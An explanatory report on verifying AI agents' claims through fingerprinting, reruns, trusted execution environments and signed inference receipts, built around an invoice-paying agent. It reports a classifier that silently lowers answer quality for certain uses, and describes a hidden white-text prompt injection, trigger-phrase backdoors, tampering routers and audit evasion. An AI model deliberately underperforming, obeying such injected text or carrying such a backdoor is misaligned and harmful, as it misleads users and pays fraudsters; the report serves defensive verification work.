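# Verifying AI agents with white-box access, hardware attestation and zero-knowledge proofs

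## What an outsider can and cannot check about an AI agent

An AI agent is a program that runs a language model in a loop with tools. The program sends the model a task and a list of tools, and the model replies with text or with a request, such as a database search or a bank transfer. The program carries out the request, adds the result to the conversation and calls the model again. A vendor usually holds the model and often runs the program too, so its customers see only the inputs and outputs. Verification means giving those customers better evidence than the vendor's word about what happened in between.

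Suppose a firm hires an agent to handle its invoices. The agent reads the bills that suppliers email, compares them with purchase orders and pays the ones that match. It runs on a vendor's servers, and the vendor says it uses a particular model that an outside laboratory has audited. The vendor is the operator, the party that runs the agent and makes claims about it. The firm is the verifier, the party that wants to check those claims, though an auditor, a regulator or another agent could also be the verifier. The firm chose this vendor because of the audit, which is useful only if the audited model is the one reading the invoices. *AViD Workshop 2026*, a workshop report from the research organisation FAR.AI, likewise says that evaluation results stop being valid once a modified version runs in place of the model that was tested.

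### The parts of an agent

*VET Your Agent* (Grigor, Birnbach and colleagues, 2025) defines an agent as a core, which is the model that does the reasoning, and a set of authorised tools. It treats whoever controls the machine as the main adversary, able to replace the model, tamper with inputs, invent or suppress outputs, or show only favourable results. A finer division helps for the invoice agent because each part can change independently.

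| Part | In the invoice agent | A change the firm would not see |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The billions of numbers that make up the trained model | A cheaper model answers under the same name |
| System prompt | The vendor's standing instructions, such as a rule against paying unmatched invoices | The vendor drops that rule |
| Surrounding code | The loop itself, with its filters, settings and payment limits | A new setting cuts the model's reasoning short to save money |
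| Tools | The email reader, the purchase-order lookup, the payment function | The payment function keeps its name and runs different code |
| Memory | Notes from earlier runs, such as each supplier's usual bank account | Someone edits an account number |
| Output stream | Replies on their way from the model to the program that acts on them | An intermediary rewrites a payment instruction |

According to Grigor and colleagues, some developers have already impersonated their own agents for financial gain, and others have allegedly manipulated an agent's outputs to advertise crypto tokens or authorise salary payouts.

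The code around a model can change its answers while the weights stay as advertised, so it deserves more suspicion than it usually gets. Forethought's *Notes on Inference Integrity* discusses Anthropic's June 9 document describing its Claude Fable model. As published, the document provided for a classifier on top of the model. If the classifier detected that someone was using Fable to develop frontier language models, the quality of the answers would silently drop. A smaller effect appears in *the name is not the model*, which compares ways of accessing the same Google model. On Google's own service, 73% of refusals cited a "strict refusal" rule that appeared nowhere in the prompt, and that share fell to zero further along the chain of resellers.

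An agent's tools can change in the same way. Zhou (2026), in *Governing Dynamic Capabilities*, describes an agent certified to write and test code that then adds a web browser from a plugin marketplace. Its credentials remain valid because they never covered its list of tools.

The output stream is exposed when an agent reaches its model through a router, an intermediary that offers several providers' models at one address. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026) explains that the router holds the full text of every prompt, reply and tool result, and that an agent that receives a tampered tool call executes it. *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* (2026) cites work by Liu and colleagues, who found malicious routers in the wild that could manipulate tool calls or steal secrets.

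### Five claims

When the vendor says that its agent "runs the audited model securely", it is making several claims at once, and they need different evidence.

1. **Which weights.** The model that answered is the audited one, number for number.
2. **Which code.** The system prompt, filters, tools and payment limits are the ones the vendor described.
3. **This input gave this output.** The instruction to pay $4,200 to a certain account came from running that model and code on this invoice and the stored memory, and nobody altered it afterwards.
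4. **Privacy.** Nobody outside the agreed system read or kept the invoices.
5. **Good behaviour.** The agent pays what the firm owes and nothing else, even when a supplier is trying to fool it.

The first four concern execution: what ran, on which data, and who could see it. They do not show that the agent will behave well. Suppose a fraudster sends an invoice with an instruction, in white text on a white background, to pay into a new bank account. The audited model, running in exactly the code that the vendor described, may obey. Every record of the run would then be accurate, even though the firm had paid the fraudster. Evidence about execution lets the firm apply the audit's findings to the system it is paying for, but it does not show whether the audit tested for hidden text.

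The execution claims also don't imply one another. Fable's classifier would have changed what users received while leaving the claim about the weights true. A vendor can also serve the right model with the right code and still keep copies of every invoice.

### Why black-box testing settles little

Black-box access means that the verifier can only send inputs and read outputs. The firm has this by default. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI companies often restrict outside evaluators to it as well. The natural test is to send the same questions to the agent's model and to the model's official service, then compare the answers.

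Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, studied "shadow APIs", services that resell access to well-known models without documenting where the answers come from. They found 17 such services used across 187 academic papers. Between September and December 2025, they audited three of the services, testing eight models on each, for a total of 24 endpoints. Their main tool, LLMmap, sends a fixed set of queries and measures how close the replies are to those of each model in a reference database. On 11 of the 24 endpoints (45.83%), the closest match was a different model from the one advertised. On another three, the closest match was the advertised model, but the replies were suspiciously far from its reference replies.

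It is less clear how far to trust those matches. Two of the providers' "GPT-5" endpoints matched GLM-4-9B, a small open model, yet they scored only 2 to 8 percentage points below the official GPT-5 on a competition mathematics test. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a substitute can score close to the real model on standard tasks. That is hard to believe of a nine-billion-parameter model on competition mathematics, and a mistaken match or a mixture of models behind the endpoint seems more likely. Zhang and colleagues also say that a match is evidence of which model is behind an endpoint but does not prove it.

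The error rates were measured on six purpose-built endpoints, three honest and three with a swapped model. LLMmap missed 5% of the swaps and wrongly flagged 3% of the honest cases. A second method, which tests whether two sets of answers come from the same distribution, missed 18.67% of the swaps and wrongly flagged 4.67% of the honest cases. These figures are for an operator who swaps the model on every request and does not try to hide it.

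The same audit also found the opposite failure. Gemini-2.5-flash matched its fingerprint at all three providers, but its accuracy on a medical exam fell from 83.82% on the official service to about 37%. Zhang and colleagues conjecture that the providers served the real model with a reduced reasoning budget. If so, the weights claim was true but the code claim was false, which fingerprinting could not detect.

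An operator who wants to save money without being noticed would send only some requests to a cheaper model. In *What the Middleman Delivers*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) simulated this by mixing answers from cheaper models into genuine ones from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, to check their test before relying on its results. For each target model, they chose 25 questions that the official version answers correctly and at least two of three cheaper models get wrong. They asked each question five times and flagged a service when its accuracy differed enough from the official version's.

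| Share of Astra's answers replaced | Flagged, with Claude Haiku 4.5 as the substitute | Flagged, with GPT-6 Luna as the substitute |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% |
| 10% | 47.1% | 0% |
| 25% | 100% | 4.0% |
| 50% | 100% | 77.7% |
| All | 100% | 100% |

Luna is a cheaper model from the same family as Astra, which makes it the obvious substitute, and an operator could use it for a quarter of all requests with little risk that this test would detect it. Wu and colleagues point out that even these figures are optimistic, because they chose the questions using the same answers from substitute models that they later mixed in.

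Wu and colleagues tested 20 resellers on the real market and flagged seven of the ten cheap ones, compared with two of the ten that charged the official price or more. With samples this small, the gap could be chance (p = 0.07), and Zhang and colleagues found that price did not predict quality. When Wu and colleagues repeated their measurements 11 to 18 days later, seven of 35 combinations of reseller and model had gained or lost a flag. An outsider also cannot tell from a flag which model is behind the service, because an altered prompt or a cached reply can also shift accuracy.

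Better questions would help only up to a point, because random checks can miss rare swaps. Suppose a check could show with certainty whether the right model answered a given call. If the vendor swaps the model on a fraction ε of calls, *n* random checks all come back clean with probability (1 − ε)ⁿ. Setting this equal to α, the risk of error the firm will accept, gives ε = 1 − α^(1/n), the largest fraction of swaps that clean checks leave possible at that risk. Zhou derives this bound for a verifier who re-runs recorded calls. With 300 clean checks and α at 5%, ε is about 1%. If an agent pays 2,000 invoices a month, another model could still handle 20 of them, possibly the 20 largest.

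That arithmetic also holds only if the operator cannot recognise a check. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) warns that a dishonest provider could spot specially built test queries and route them to the genuine model. Disguising the checks as ordinary traffic makes this harder, to a degree that depends on the operator. *Trust from afar*, a paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, reports experiments on altered copies of the small model GPT-2, in which detection depended mainly on the choice of questions. A backdoored copy passed every ordinary set of questions and failed only on a single question written around its trigger. A firm that does not know the trigger would be unlikely to write such a question. The paper concludes that no statistical test can, on its own, rule out a switch of models at audit time.

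Black-box testing is least able to check privacy claims, because stealing an invoice doesn't change the reply. The best a tester can do is plant bait. Constantin's *Dragos planted 2m secrets in AI prompts and caught 3 hacked providers* (2026) reports that the security company Dragos did this on a large scale and disclosed in November 2026 that it had found months of prompt theft. Dragos used canary tokens, secrets that reveal a theft when somebody tries to use them. In response, the large routing service OpenRouter dropped three providers and withdrew the "zero data retention" label from 125 endpoints, some of them only as a precaution, according to its *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026). The firm could plant fake invoices containing such tokens. If somebody tries to use one, the firm has good evidence of a leak, but if nobody does, a thief may just not have tried yet.

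### Hashes, signatures and commitments

Stronger evidence rests on three cryptographic tools.

A hash is a short fingerprint of a file. It changes if anyone alters the file, and nobody can feasibly make a different file with the same hash. Zhou hashes an agent's whole list of tools with the standard function SHA-256, so the hash changes if a vendor secretly adds a second payment tool to the invoice agent.

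Only the holder of a secret key can compute a digital signature for a message, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. *Rewriting the Response Path* (2026) proposes that the model's provider sign each reply. If a router then changes the account number in a payment instruction, the signature will no longer match, even though the new instruction looks well formed.

A commitment is a short value that fixes some data without revealing it, so whoever published the value cannot later pass off other data as the original. *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* (Constantin, 2026) describes a scheme in which a provider publishes a fingerprint of its secret weights before it answers anyone. A plain hash nearly works as a commitment to a model with billions of weights, but it fails to hide something as guessable as a bank account number, because an outsider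 can hash every possible number and look for the match. Commitment schemes therefore usually mix in a random value.

All of these fix data without showing what a computer did with it. The vendor can publish the audited model's hash, sign it, and then answer the firm's requests with something else. The firm needs a link between the published hash and the run that produced a particular payment.

With white-box access, the verifier can read the model's weights and internal activations and run the model itself. Few operators will give a customer this access, because the model is their most valuable asset. They may agree to run the model inside a trusted execution environment, a part of a processor or virtual machine that is meant to keep even the machine's owner out, and to hand over a hardware-signed report of the model and code inside. This arrangement could be called "attested-box" access,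 though the term is not established. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* applies the idea to privacy, with customer data readable only inside servers whose trustworthiness can be proved. With zero-knowledge machine learning, or zkML, the operator commits to its weights and then proves mathematically, without revealing them, that they turned a given input into a given output. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) proposes using such proofs to detect when a routing service secretly substitutes another model to cut its costs.

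## White-box and attested-box verification compared

White-box access lets the verifier run the model and read its weights and activations (the intermediate numbers it computes between input and answer). It is the deepest level on a scale of access that Charnock and colleagues set out for outside evaluators.

| Depth | What the evaluator gets | What this allows |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Inputs and outputs, sometimes with the model's written reasoning or a version without safety training | Questioning the model and trying to trick it |
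| Grey-box | The probability of each possible next token (a word or part of one), some activations, fine-tuning on the evaluator's own data | Measuring how likely an answer is without sampling it; training the model to bring out hidden abilities |
| White-box | All activations and gradients, and fine-tuning towards any objective | Attacks calculated from the model's internals; probes for internal signs of, say, lying |

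The deeper levels help most with rare behaviour. Suppose the invoice agent's model would approve a certain forged invoice once in 10,000 runs. A black-box tester would need about 30,000 attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing it once. A tester who can read token probabilities can calculate the chance of approval in a single pass, by feeding the model the forged invoice along with the approval and multiplying the probabilities of the approval's tokens.

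Gradients show how quickly the model's answer changes as each internal number changes. A tester can use them to calculate which change to an invoice or an activation would push the model towards paying, instead of guessing at wordings. Charnock and colleagues cite work in which gradient-based attacks uncovered dangerous behaviour that questioning had missed.

Their definition of white-box access doesn't require the evaluator to hold the weights. An evaluator could work through an interface while the weights stay on the developer's servers, which lowers the risk of theft. But this is a weakness when checking an operator's claims, because the evaluator has to trust the operator about which model is behind the interface. The stricter definition, under which verifiers run the model themselves, avoids that problem.

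### Checking an output by rerunning the model

A verifier with the weights can also check a particular output. If the vendor's records contain an invoice and the payment instruction that the model supposedly produced from it, the verifier can run the same input through the same weights and compare the outputs, but these often differ even when the vendor's records are accurate.

Computers store these numbers with limited precision and round after every addition, so the order of the additions affects the result. In Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, for example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1. Eight numbers whose true sum is zero gave 102 different totals when added in 10,000 random orders.

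According to Thinking Machines, batching is the main reason a model can answer the same request differently. A server handles several customers' requests together, and its code splits up the additions differently depending on how many there are, so the answer depends slightly on how busy the server was. People often blame the many processor cores of a GPU, the chip that runs most models, for finishing in an unpredictable order. But the same matrix multiplication, repeated 1,000 times on a GPU, gives identical results.

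These differences are tiny, but a model generates each token from the ones before it, so one changed token can change the rest of a reply. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* finds the problem especially pronounced in reasoning models, whose long chains of thought can diverge after an early rounding difference. In one test, 1,000 runs of a large Qwen model on the same input gave 80 different outputs, even though the software always picked the most likely token.

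Engineers can remove much of this variation by fixing the order of additions regardless of batch size. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes doing this in SGLang, a widely used program for serving models. The verifier can then compare results exactly if it has the same model, software and type of chip as the operator. Otherwise, it has to allow for some difference.

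Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, worked out how to keep that allowance small. A common way for serving software to choose a token is to add random noise to the model's score for every candidate and take the highest total:

zᵢ = ℓᵢ + T·gᵢ

Here ℓᵢ is the model's score for token *i*, gᵢ is the noise, and T is the temperature, which controls how random the choice of token is. The noise comes from a seed, so a verifier who knows the seed can reproduce it exactly. The check has three steps.

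1. The verifier feeds the prompt and the vendor's whole reply through its own copy of the model. This is several times faster than generating the reply, because the model can process all the tokens at once.
2. At each position, the verifier finds the token it would have chosen itself and subtracts the total for the vendor's token from the total for its own. The result is zero if the two tokens match, small if they were nearly tied, and large if rounding cannot plausibly explain the choice.
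3. The verifier averages these gaps over many tokens and flags the vendor if the average exceeds a threshold set from honest runs.

More than 98% of tokens matched exactly. The method could detect a model compressed from 16 bits per weight to 4, a common way to save money, within 300 tokens. Subtler changes typically took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect. The firm should choose the seed, because a vendor that chose it could try many seeds and keep the reply it liked best.

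### What a tolerance lets through

Any threshold misses changes that stay below it. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, one of three models that Karvonen and colleagues tested, their standard score could not reliably detect a temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0 when the honest runs came from several types of chip. Deciding what counts as honest also takes some judgement. One legitimate software library differed from the others about as much as one of the deliberate misconfigurations did, and they left that library out of their main baseline.

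A vendor might also exploit that margin on purpose. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) tests small malicious changes to a model's activations and finds that, in the common 16-bit format bfloat16, many fall within or near the range of ordinary rounding error. It recommends using at least 32-bit numbers to check outputs. It also argues that the attack is difficult in practice, because the attacker has to solve an optimisation problem while a customer waits for a reply. This argument is weaker for invoices, because a vendor could process them overnight.

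How much room an attacker still has depends heavily on how the threshold is set. *TAO* (2025) compares limits derived from the theory of rounding errors with limits measured from honest runs. Under theoretical limits, attackers changed the decision of the model Qwen3-8B in up to 2.4% of attempts, and halving the limits cut this to 0.6%. Under measured limits, they made almost no progress. Measured limits are therefore the better choice, but they have to fit the model. Zhou found that nine models from seven providers varied by a factor of 5.8 in how consistently they reproduced their own outputs. *Communication-Efficient Verifiable Attention for LLM Inference* (2026) explicitly leaves the remaining gap open, treating any change within its tolerance as rounding noise.

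Comparing activations is more sensitive than comparing tokens. If the vendor sends a compressed copy of the model's activations with each reply, two tokens are enough to detect the 4-bit model. But the vendor could still write a payment instruction by hand, run the audited model over it, and send the firm genuine activations. Karvonen and colleagues point out that matching activations show only that the model could have processed the text, not that it wrote it. The check with a shared seed covers this case.

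Reruns also depend on honest records, because a vendor who chooses which conversations to hand over can leave out the bad ones. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, from the AI risk research institute MIRI, proposes recording traffic with network taps and committing to the records before anyone picks a sample. The reruns would then take place at a site cut off from outside networks.

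The invoice firm's main obstacle is that its vendor will not hand over its model weights. Karvonen and colleagues say their methods cannot check a provider whose weights are closed.

### Evidence about a model that stays closed

In attested-box verification, the verifier receives a signed report from the trusted execution environment (TEE). The report contains a measurement, which is a hash of the model and code loaded in the TEE, and the signing key chains back to the chip maker. Published work describes similar arrangements under other names, such as confidential inference, attestable audits and remote attestation.

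Bicakci (2026), in *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model*, describes a public body that has to keep its model closed. If applicants for research grants could study the model that scores their proposals, they would tailor their proposals to it. Yet a rejected applicant should be able to find out whether the agency used the scoring rules it had announced. In the proposed design, the TEE signs a record linking the submission, the model, the scoring rules and the result, and an appeals board can check this record without seeing the weights. Bicakci notes that the record doesn't prove that the evaluation was fair or scientifically correct.

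The record also covers only what the operator chose to measure. *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (2026) warns that some deployments measure how the machine started up but not the model file. A vendor could then show the firm a valid signature that doesn't show which model is running. Even if the measurement is complete, the firm still has to trust the chip maker.

The two approaches support the five claims about the invoice agent very differently.

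| Claim | White-box access | Attested-box evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Which weights | Certain for the verifier's own copy; for the model that customers use, only through reruns | Yes, if the measurement includes the weights |
| Which code | Only for code the operator hands over; reruns can catch a changed sampling setting but not a changed payment tool | Yes, for code inside the TEE |
| This input gave this output | Yes, within a tolerance, with complete records and a known seed | Yes, if the attested code signs the input and output together |
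| Privacy | No, and the verifier has to read the invoices to rerun them | Yes, if the TEE is secure and the attested code leaks nothing |
| Good behaviour | The strongest evidence available, though never complete | None |

White-box access lets an evaluator examine a model's properties, but it doesn't show that the operator is serving that model to its customers. Attestation can identify the model being served, though it gives no information about that model's properties.

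### A swap, a backdoor and an unknown hash

Suppose an auditor spends a month with the weights of the invoice model and approves it, and the vendor then replaces it with a cheaper version. The audit still accurately describes the old model, but that model no longer handles the firm's invoices. This can happen without any dishonesty. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for at least 20 business days for most outside evaluations, and Charnock and colleagues note that an unreleased model can change significantly in that time. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, say that some findings may become misleading within days or weeks, and want findings to lapse automatically when the assumptions behind them fail.

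Attestation could provide the trigger. The auditor puts the model's hash in the audit report, and the firm's software refuses to send invoices to a model with any other hash. But a hash changes just as completely for a small bug fix as for a new model. The firm learns that the audit no longer strictly applies, but not whether the change matters. If the vendor updates every week, people at the firm would soon be tempted to approve each new hash without checking the change.

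In the second case, someone has trained the model to approve any invoice that contains a particular phrase. Every signature is valid because the vendor is running the model it declared. As *AI Identity* (2026) puts it, "a TEE will faithfully execute whatever code it is given". An auditor with white-box access is more likely to find the backdoor than one who can only query the model, but may still miss it. Attestation helps once the fraud is discovered, because the signed records show which model approved the payments and the vendor cannot blame a different one.

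In the third case, the firm receives a valid report with a hash it has never seen. It can check later whether the model is still the same, but it doesn't know what the model is. When code is open, it is easy to find out what a hash stands for. In *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026), developers run an agent in a TEE behind an open-source guardrail, a filter that enforces safety rules. Users can calculate the guardrail's expected hash from the published code and compare it with the one in the report. Nobody outside the vendor can do this for closed weights, so somebody who has handled the file has to say what the hash stands for, and if that is the vendor, the firm is again relying on the vendor's word.

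### Attestable Audits

In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) connect the hash to an audit by running the audit inside a TEE. The auditor never sees the model's weights, and the provider never sees the test questions, which it might otherwise train the model on. The design has three steps.

1. **Preparation.** This step is optional. A TEE receives the encrypted model, makes a smaller version with fewer bits per weight, and publishes signed hashes of both, so that others can accept one as a version of the other.
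2. **Audit.** A new TEE creates an encryption key and publishes a signed report of the software it started with. The provider and the auditor each check this report, then use the key to send in the model and the tests. The TEE runs the tests and publishes a single overall score in a public log, with a signed record of the model and the tests that produced it.
3. **Use.** Another TEE fetches these records, loads the model and shuts down if the hash is wrong. With each reply, the user gets a signed record that links the model, the prompt, the reply and the audit score.

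In the second step, Schnabl and colleagues say that the signature ties the score to the model and the tests, but their pseudocode signs only the two hashes and publishes the score separately. Anyone building the system would need to fix this, because following the pseudocode literally would leave the score unprotected.

The threat model includes attackers who control the network and attackers with physical or administrator access to the machine, who might copy its memory or restore an earlier state. It excludes attacks that only take the service offline. Everyone still has to trust the hardware maker, which in the prototype was Amazon Web Services, also the owner of the machines. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the steps on several makers' hardware so that each party can choose whom to trust, but then a break in any one maker's hardware could expose the model and the test questions.

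The prototype ran a 4-bit version of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, which provided no GPU. It processed 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks: MMLU (multiple-choice questions), XSum (summarization) and ToxicChat (whether a model can be led into toxic replies). The comparison runs used the 4-bit model outside the enclave on two CPU machines and the 16-bit model on a GPU.

| | Enclave, 4 cores | No enclave, 4 cores | No enclave, 8 cores | GPU, 16-bit model |
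|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price per hour | $0.38 | $0.19 | $0.38 | $0.89 |
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 3.54 | 202 |
| Price per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $3.01 | $0.12 |
| MMLU accuracy | 51.4% | 52.6% | 48.6% | 58.9% |
| Summary similarity score | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.58 |
| Toxic replies | 2.4% | 2.0% | 1.7% | 2.6% |

On the same number of cores, the enclave made the model only about 10% slower, but the cost per token more than doubled because the enclave needed a larger machine. At the paper's prices, the enclave cost about 48 times as much as the GPU. The paper reports an overhead of 21.7 times, but that is the ratio for an ordinary CPU without an enclave. Nearly all of the enclave's extra cost comes from running without a GPU, and Schnabl and colleagues expected that GPUs with TEE support could reduce the overhead to about five times.

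The paper attributes the small differences among the three CPU runs to random sampling, and their lower scores compared with the GPU to the smaller number format and a shorter input limit. The gap between CPU and GPU scores is a problem for the preparation step, where users have to accept an audit of the small model as a fair approximation of the full one. Here the two were 7.5 percentage points apart on MMLU, and it isn't safe to assume that they would agree on something rare, such as whether to pay a particular forged invoice.

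The benchmarks are also black-box tests, even though they run inside attested hardware. The firm learns only how the model did on those prompts, and a toxicity score is little evidence about invoice fraud. The design also starts every user session with empty memory, to keep one user's prompts from leaking to the next. An agent that has to remember each supplier's usual bank account would need a separate way to keep that information between sessions.

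A TEE could also host deeper tests. *auditor in a box tools for third party auditing* explains that information leaves a TEE only if the signed code releases it, so an auditor's program could inspect the weights without anyone outside reading them. Tinfoil (2026), a company that hosts TEEs, describes working with the Brussels think tank Pour Demain on a system that lets auditors record a model's activations and steer its internal representations inside the TEE, with controls on what they can take out. Setting those controls will be hard because, as Charnock and colleagues warn, activations and gradients can help someone reconstruct parts of a model. A provider will therefore want to release very little, while an auditor who finds something strange will want to see more.

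## How a trusted execution environment attests to a model run

The vendor in the invoice example will not show anyone its model, so the firm's software has to use signed evidence to decide whether a machine is fit to receive an invoice. It has to do this before sending anything, because data that the wrong machine has read cannot be taken back. *From Models to Services* (2026) points out that a customer can neither switch on a TEE nor check its attestation unless the provider gives them access. Some providers now do, including the AI company Cohere, whose *Remote Attestation* documents each step for an encrypted service that the company offers.

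### The protected machine

A large model runs on GPUs controlled by an ordinary processor, and the TEE has to cover both. On the processor, the TEE is usually a confidential virtual machine. A virtual machine is a complete computer simulated in software, and the hypervisor, the program that runs it, can normally read all of its memory. Intel's Trust Domain Extensions (TDX) and AMD's SEV-SNP prevent this. The processor encrypts everything a confidential virtual machine writes to its private memory, using a separate key for each machine that the hypervisor cannot access.

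Nvidia has published less about its GPUs. In *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025) inferred how the H100's confidential mode works by watching its drivers and reading patents. They also tried to read the GPU's control registers from outside the virtual machine, as an attacker who controlled the server would. The share of addresses that returned data was 7.94% with confidential mode off and 0.02% (1,042 addresses) with it on. Nvidia does not document what those 1,042 addresses are for.

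This isolation blocks outside access, but it doesn't stop the software inside from sending data out. *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (Shiina, Takahashi and colleagues, 2026) notes that a confidential virtual machine does not itself limit network traffic or disk writes. The software could therefore email every invoice to the vendor's administrators, even though they are locked out of the machine. The firm needs attestation to find out which software is inside. TEEs are meant to stop attackers who work through software, according to *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), so it also matters who has physical access to the hardware.

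### From start-up to the first invoice

A request to an attested model goes through roughly these steps.

1. The virtual machine loads. Before it runs, the processor hashes its initial memory. Intel calls this launch measurement MRTD, and AMD calls it MEASUREMENT. As more software loads, the machine can add further hashes to special registers, using the rule: new value = H(old value ‖ new hash), where ‖ means joining the two end to end. Nobody can remove an entry without restarting the machine. Intel provides four of these registers, and AMD machines can use a virtual security chip for the same purpose.
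2. The GPU boots in confidential mode and agrees on a secret with its driver inside the virtual machine. The two sides derive keys from this secret (44 of them on an H100) to protect the link between processor and GPU. Data on this link passes through memory that the host can read, so the sender encrypts it and the receiver checks it on arrival. A counter makes the check fail if someone replays old data.
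3. The GPU produces its own report. It signs with a key derived from a secret burned into the chip and from hashes of its firmware. The report holds 64 records of firmware and settings. Checking software follows a chain of five certificates up to Nvidia, asks Nvidia whether it has revoked any of them, and compares the records with Nvidia's reference values.
4. Software inside the virtual machine creates a pair of encryption keys. The private key never leaves the protected memory.
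5. The firm's software sends a nonce, a random number that it has never used before. The machine replies with a hardware-signed report that covers its measurements, the nonce and the new public key. A report saved from last week, when the machine ran different software, would have the wrong nonce.
6. The firm's software follows the signatures up to the chip makers. It checks that debugging is off and that confidential mode is on, and compares the measurements with a list of approved values.
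7. If everything matches, it encrypts the invoice with the public key from the report and sends it. Load balancers and other machines along the way can pass the request on but can't read it.

If the report did not include the public key, the vendor could forward a genuine TEE report, attach its own key, and read everything the firm sent. Some systems instead use attested TLS, which binds the report to an ordinary encrypted web connection.

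*ENCLAVEX* (Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues, 2026) reports an average time of 1.16 seconds over 100 attestations of a TDX machine with an Nvidia H200 GPU. A real service would probably take longer, because the researchers ran the checking software on the same server, stored Intel's certificates in advance, and skipped some checks that didn't support their hardware. But one attestation can cover a whole session, so a second or two is unlikely to matter to a firm that processes thousands of invoices.

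### Who appraises the evidence

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes the internet's technical standards, gives the participants names in its Remote Attestation Procedures (RATS) architecture.

| RATS role | Task | In the invoice example |
|---|---|---|
| Attester | Produces evidence about itself | The vendor's virtual machine and GPU |
| Endorser | Vouches for the hardware's keys | Intel or AMD, and Nvidia |
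| Reference value provider | Supplies the expected measurements | Usually the developer of the server software |
| Verifier | Appraises the evidence and reports a result | The firm's own software or an outside service |
| Relying party | Decides what to do with the result | The firm |

"Verifier" here means only the party that appraises the evidence. The firm is always the relying party, but it can do the appraisal itself or leave it to someone else. Cohere uses both arrangements. On AMD machines, a program on the customer's side challenges the server and checks the processor's evidence itself, which RATS calls the background-check model. On Intel machines, Cohere uses the passport model, in which an Intel service checks the evidence and issues a signed token valid for a few minutes, and the customer's program checks only the token. This requires trust in Intel's online service as well as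 its chips, but a firm using TDX has to trust Intel anyway. Even the AMD route depends on an Nvidia service to appraise the GPU.

Cohere says that its server code is open source and that anyone can rebuild it to check the reference values. *Attestable Audit* (Imamura, 2026) explains that when the code is closed, customers have to trust whoever supplies the values, as they do with closed weights.

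Imamura's remedy resembles the system Schnabl and colleagues built to audit models inside a TEE, but it also covers the server's source code. One TEE compiles the secret code and signs a record linking the hash of the code to the measurement of the compiled program. Another runs security checks on the same code and signs the results. The customer can then connect the running program to the test results without seeing the code. The prototype does much less than the full design, running a syntax check and a standard security scanner on Python scripts. Imamura also warns that a developer could run many audits and show only the good ones, so customers should specify in advance which tests they require.

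### Connecting the measurement to the model

Even when the server code is open, the launch measurement usually doesn't cover the model, because the server often reads the weights from disk after the virtual machine has started. The same problem affects a system prompt stored in a settings file.

Imamura describes a way to close this gap. The launch measurement and the later register entries identify the open-source server program, which hashes the weights as it loads them and puts the hash into the signed evidence. The firm can rely on the hash because anyone can read the code that computed it. It can then compare the hash with the one in the auditor's report.

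If the server hashed the weights file on the vendor's disk and then read the file again to load it, the vendor could swap the file in between. Duddu and He (2026), in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*, avoid this problem for users' inputs by hashing the copy already in protected memory. If the data is too large to keep there, their system checks each part against the original hash as it reads that part. A server should take the same care with weights. It needs to hash them only once, at start-up, and Duddu and He reuse that result for every answer.

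Model owners can also use attestation to protect their weights from whoever runs the server. They encrypt the weight file and have a key service release the decryption key only to a machine that passes the checks. Schambach and colleagues release secrets in their system the same way. Customers still need the hash to know which model they are getting.

### A receipt for one answer

So far, the evidence describes a machine. If the firm later disputes a payment of $4,200, it needs evidence about the answer that led to it. The TEE could request a new hardware report for every answer and include a hash of the answer in it, but this would be slow. Duddu and He instead create a signing key inside the TEE, have the hardware attest to it once, and use it for all later answers. For each answer, they compute

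σ = Sign(Hash(π, σ_in, σ_M, output), nonce)

where π is the system prompt, σ_in is the signed record of the input, and σ_M is the signed record of the weights.

*Attested Inference Receipt (AIR)* (Tsyrulnikov, 2026) proposes a common format for such records. It is an Internet-Draft, a working document that anyone can submit to the IETF, and the July 2026 version expires on January 6, 2027. On TDX, the hardware report has a 64-byte field for data chosen by the software. Under the draft, the software fills this field with a hash of several items, including the key that signs receipts, the key that protects the connection, and the nonce. The hardware's signature on the report therefore also covers the key that signs receipts.

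The draft includes a sample receipt for a small model running on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves. The receipt has all 16 required fields and neither of the two optional ones.

| Field | Value in the sample | What it records | What the firm can check it against |
|---|---|---|---|
| `iss` | cyntrisec.com | Who issued the receipt | A list of accepted issuers |
| `iat` | 1740000000 (February 19, 2025, 21:20 UTC) | When the run finished | Nothing independent; the time comes from the machine's clock |
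| `cti` | 16 bytes | A unique receipt number | Earlier receipts, to catch duplicates |
| `eat_profile` | The identifier of AIR version 1 | The format | The draft |
| `eat_nonce` (optional) | Absent | The firm's random challenge | The number the firm sent |
| `model_id` | minilm-l6-v2 | The model's name | Nothing independent |
| `model_version` | 1.0.0 | Its version | Nothing independent |
| `model_hash` | 32 bytes | A hash of the model files | The hash in the audit report |
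| `model_hash_scheme` (optional) | Absent | How to compute that hash | The schemes that the draft allows |
| `request_hash` | 32 bytes | A hash of the input | The request the firm sent |
| `response_hash` | 32 bytes | A hash of the output | The reply the firm received |
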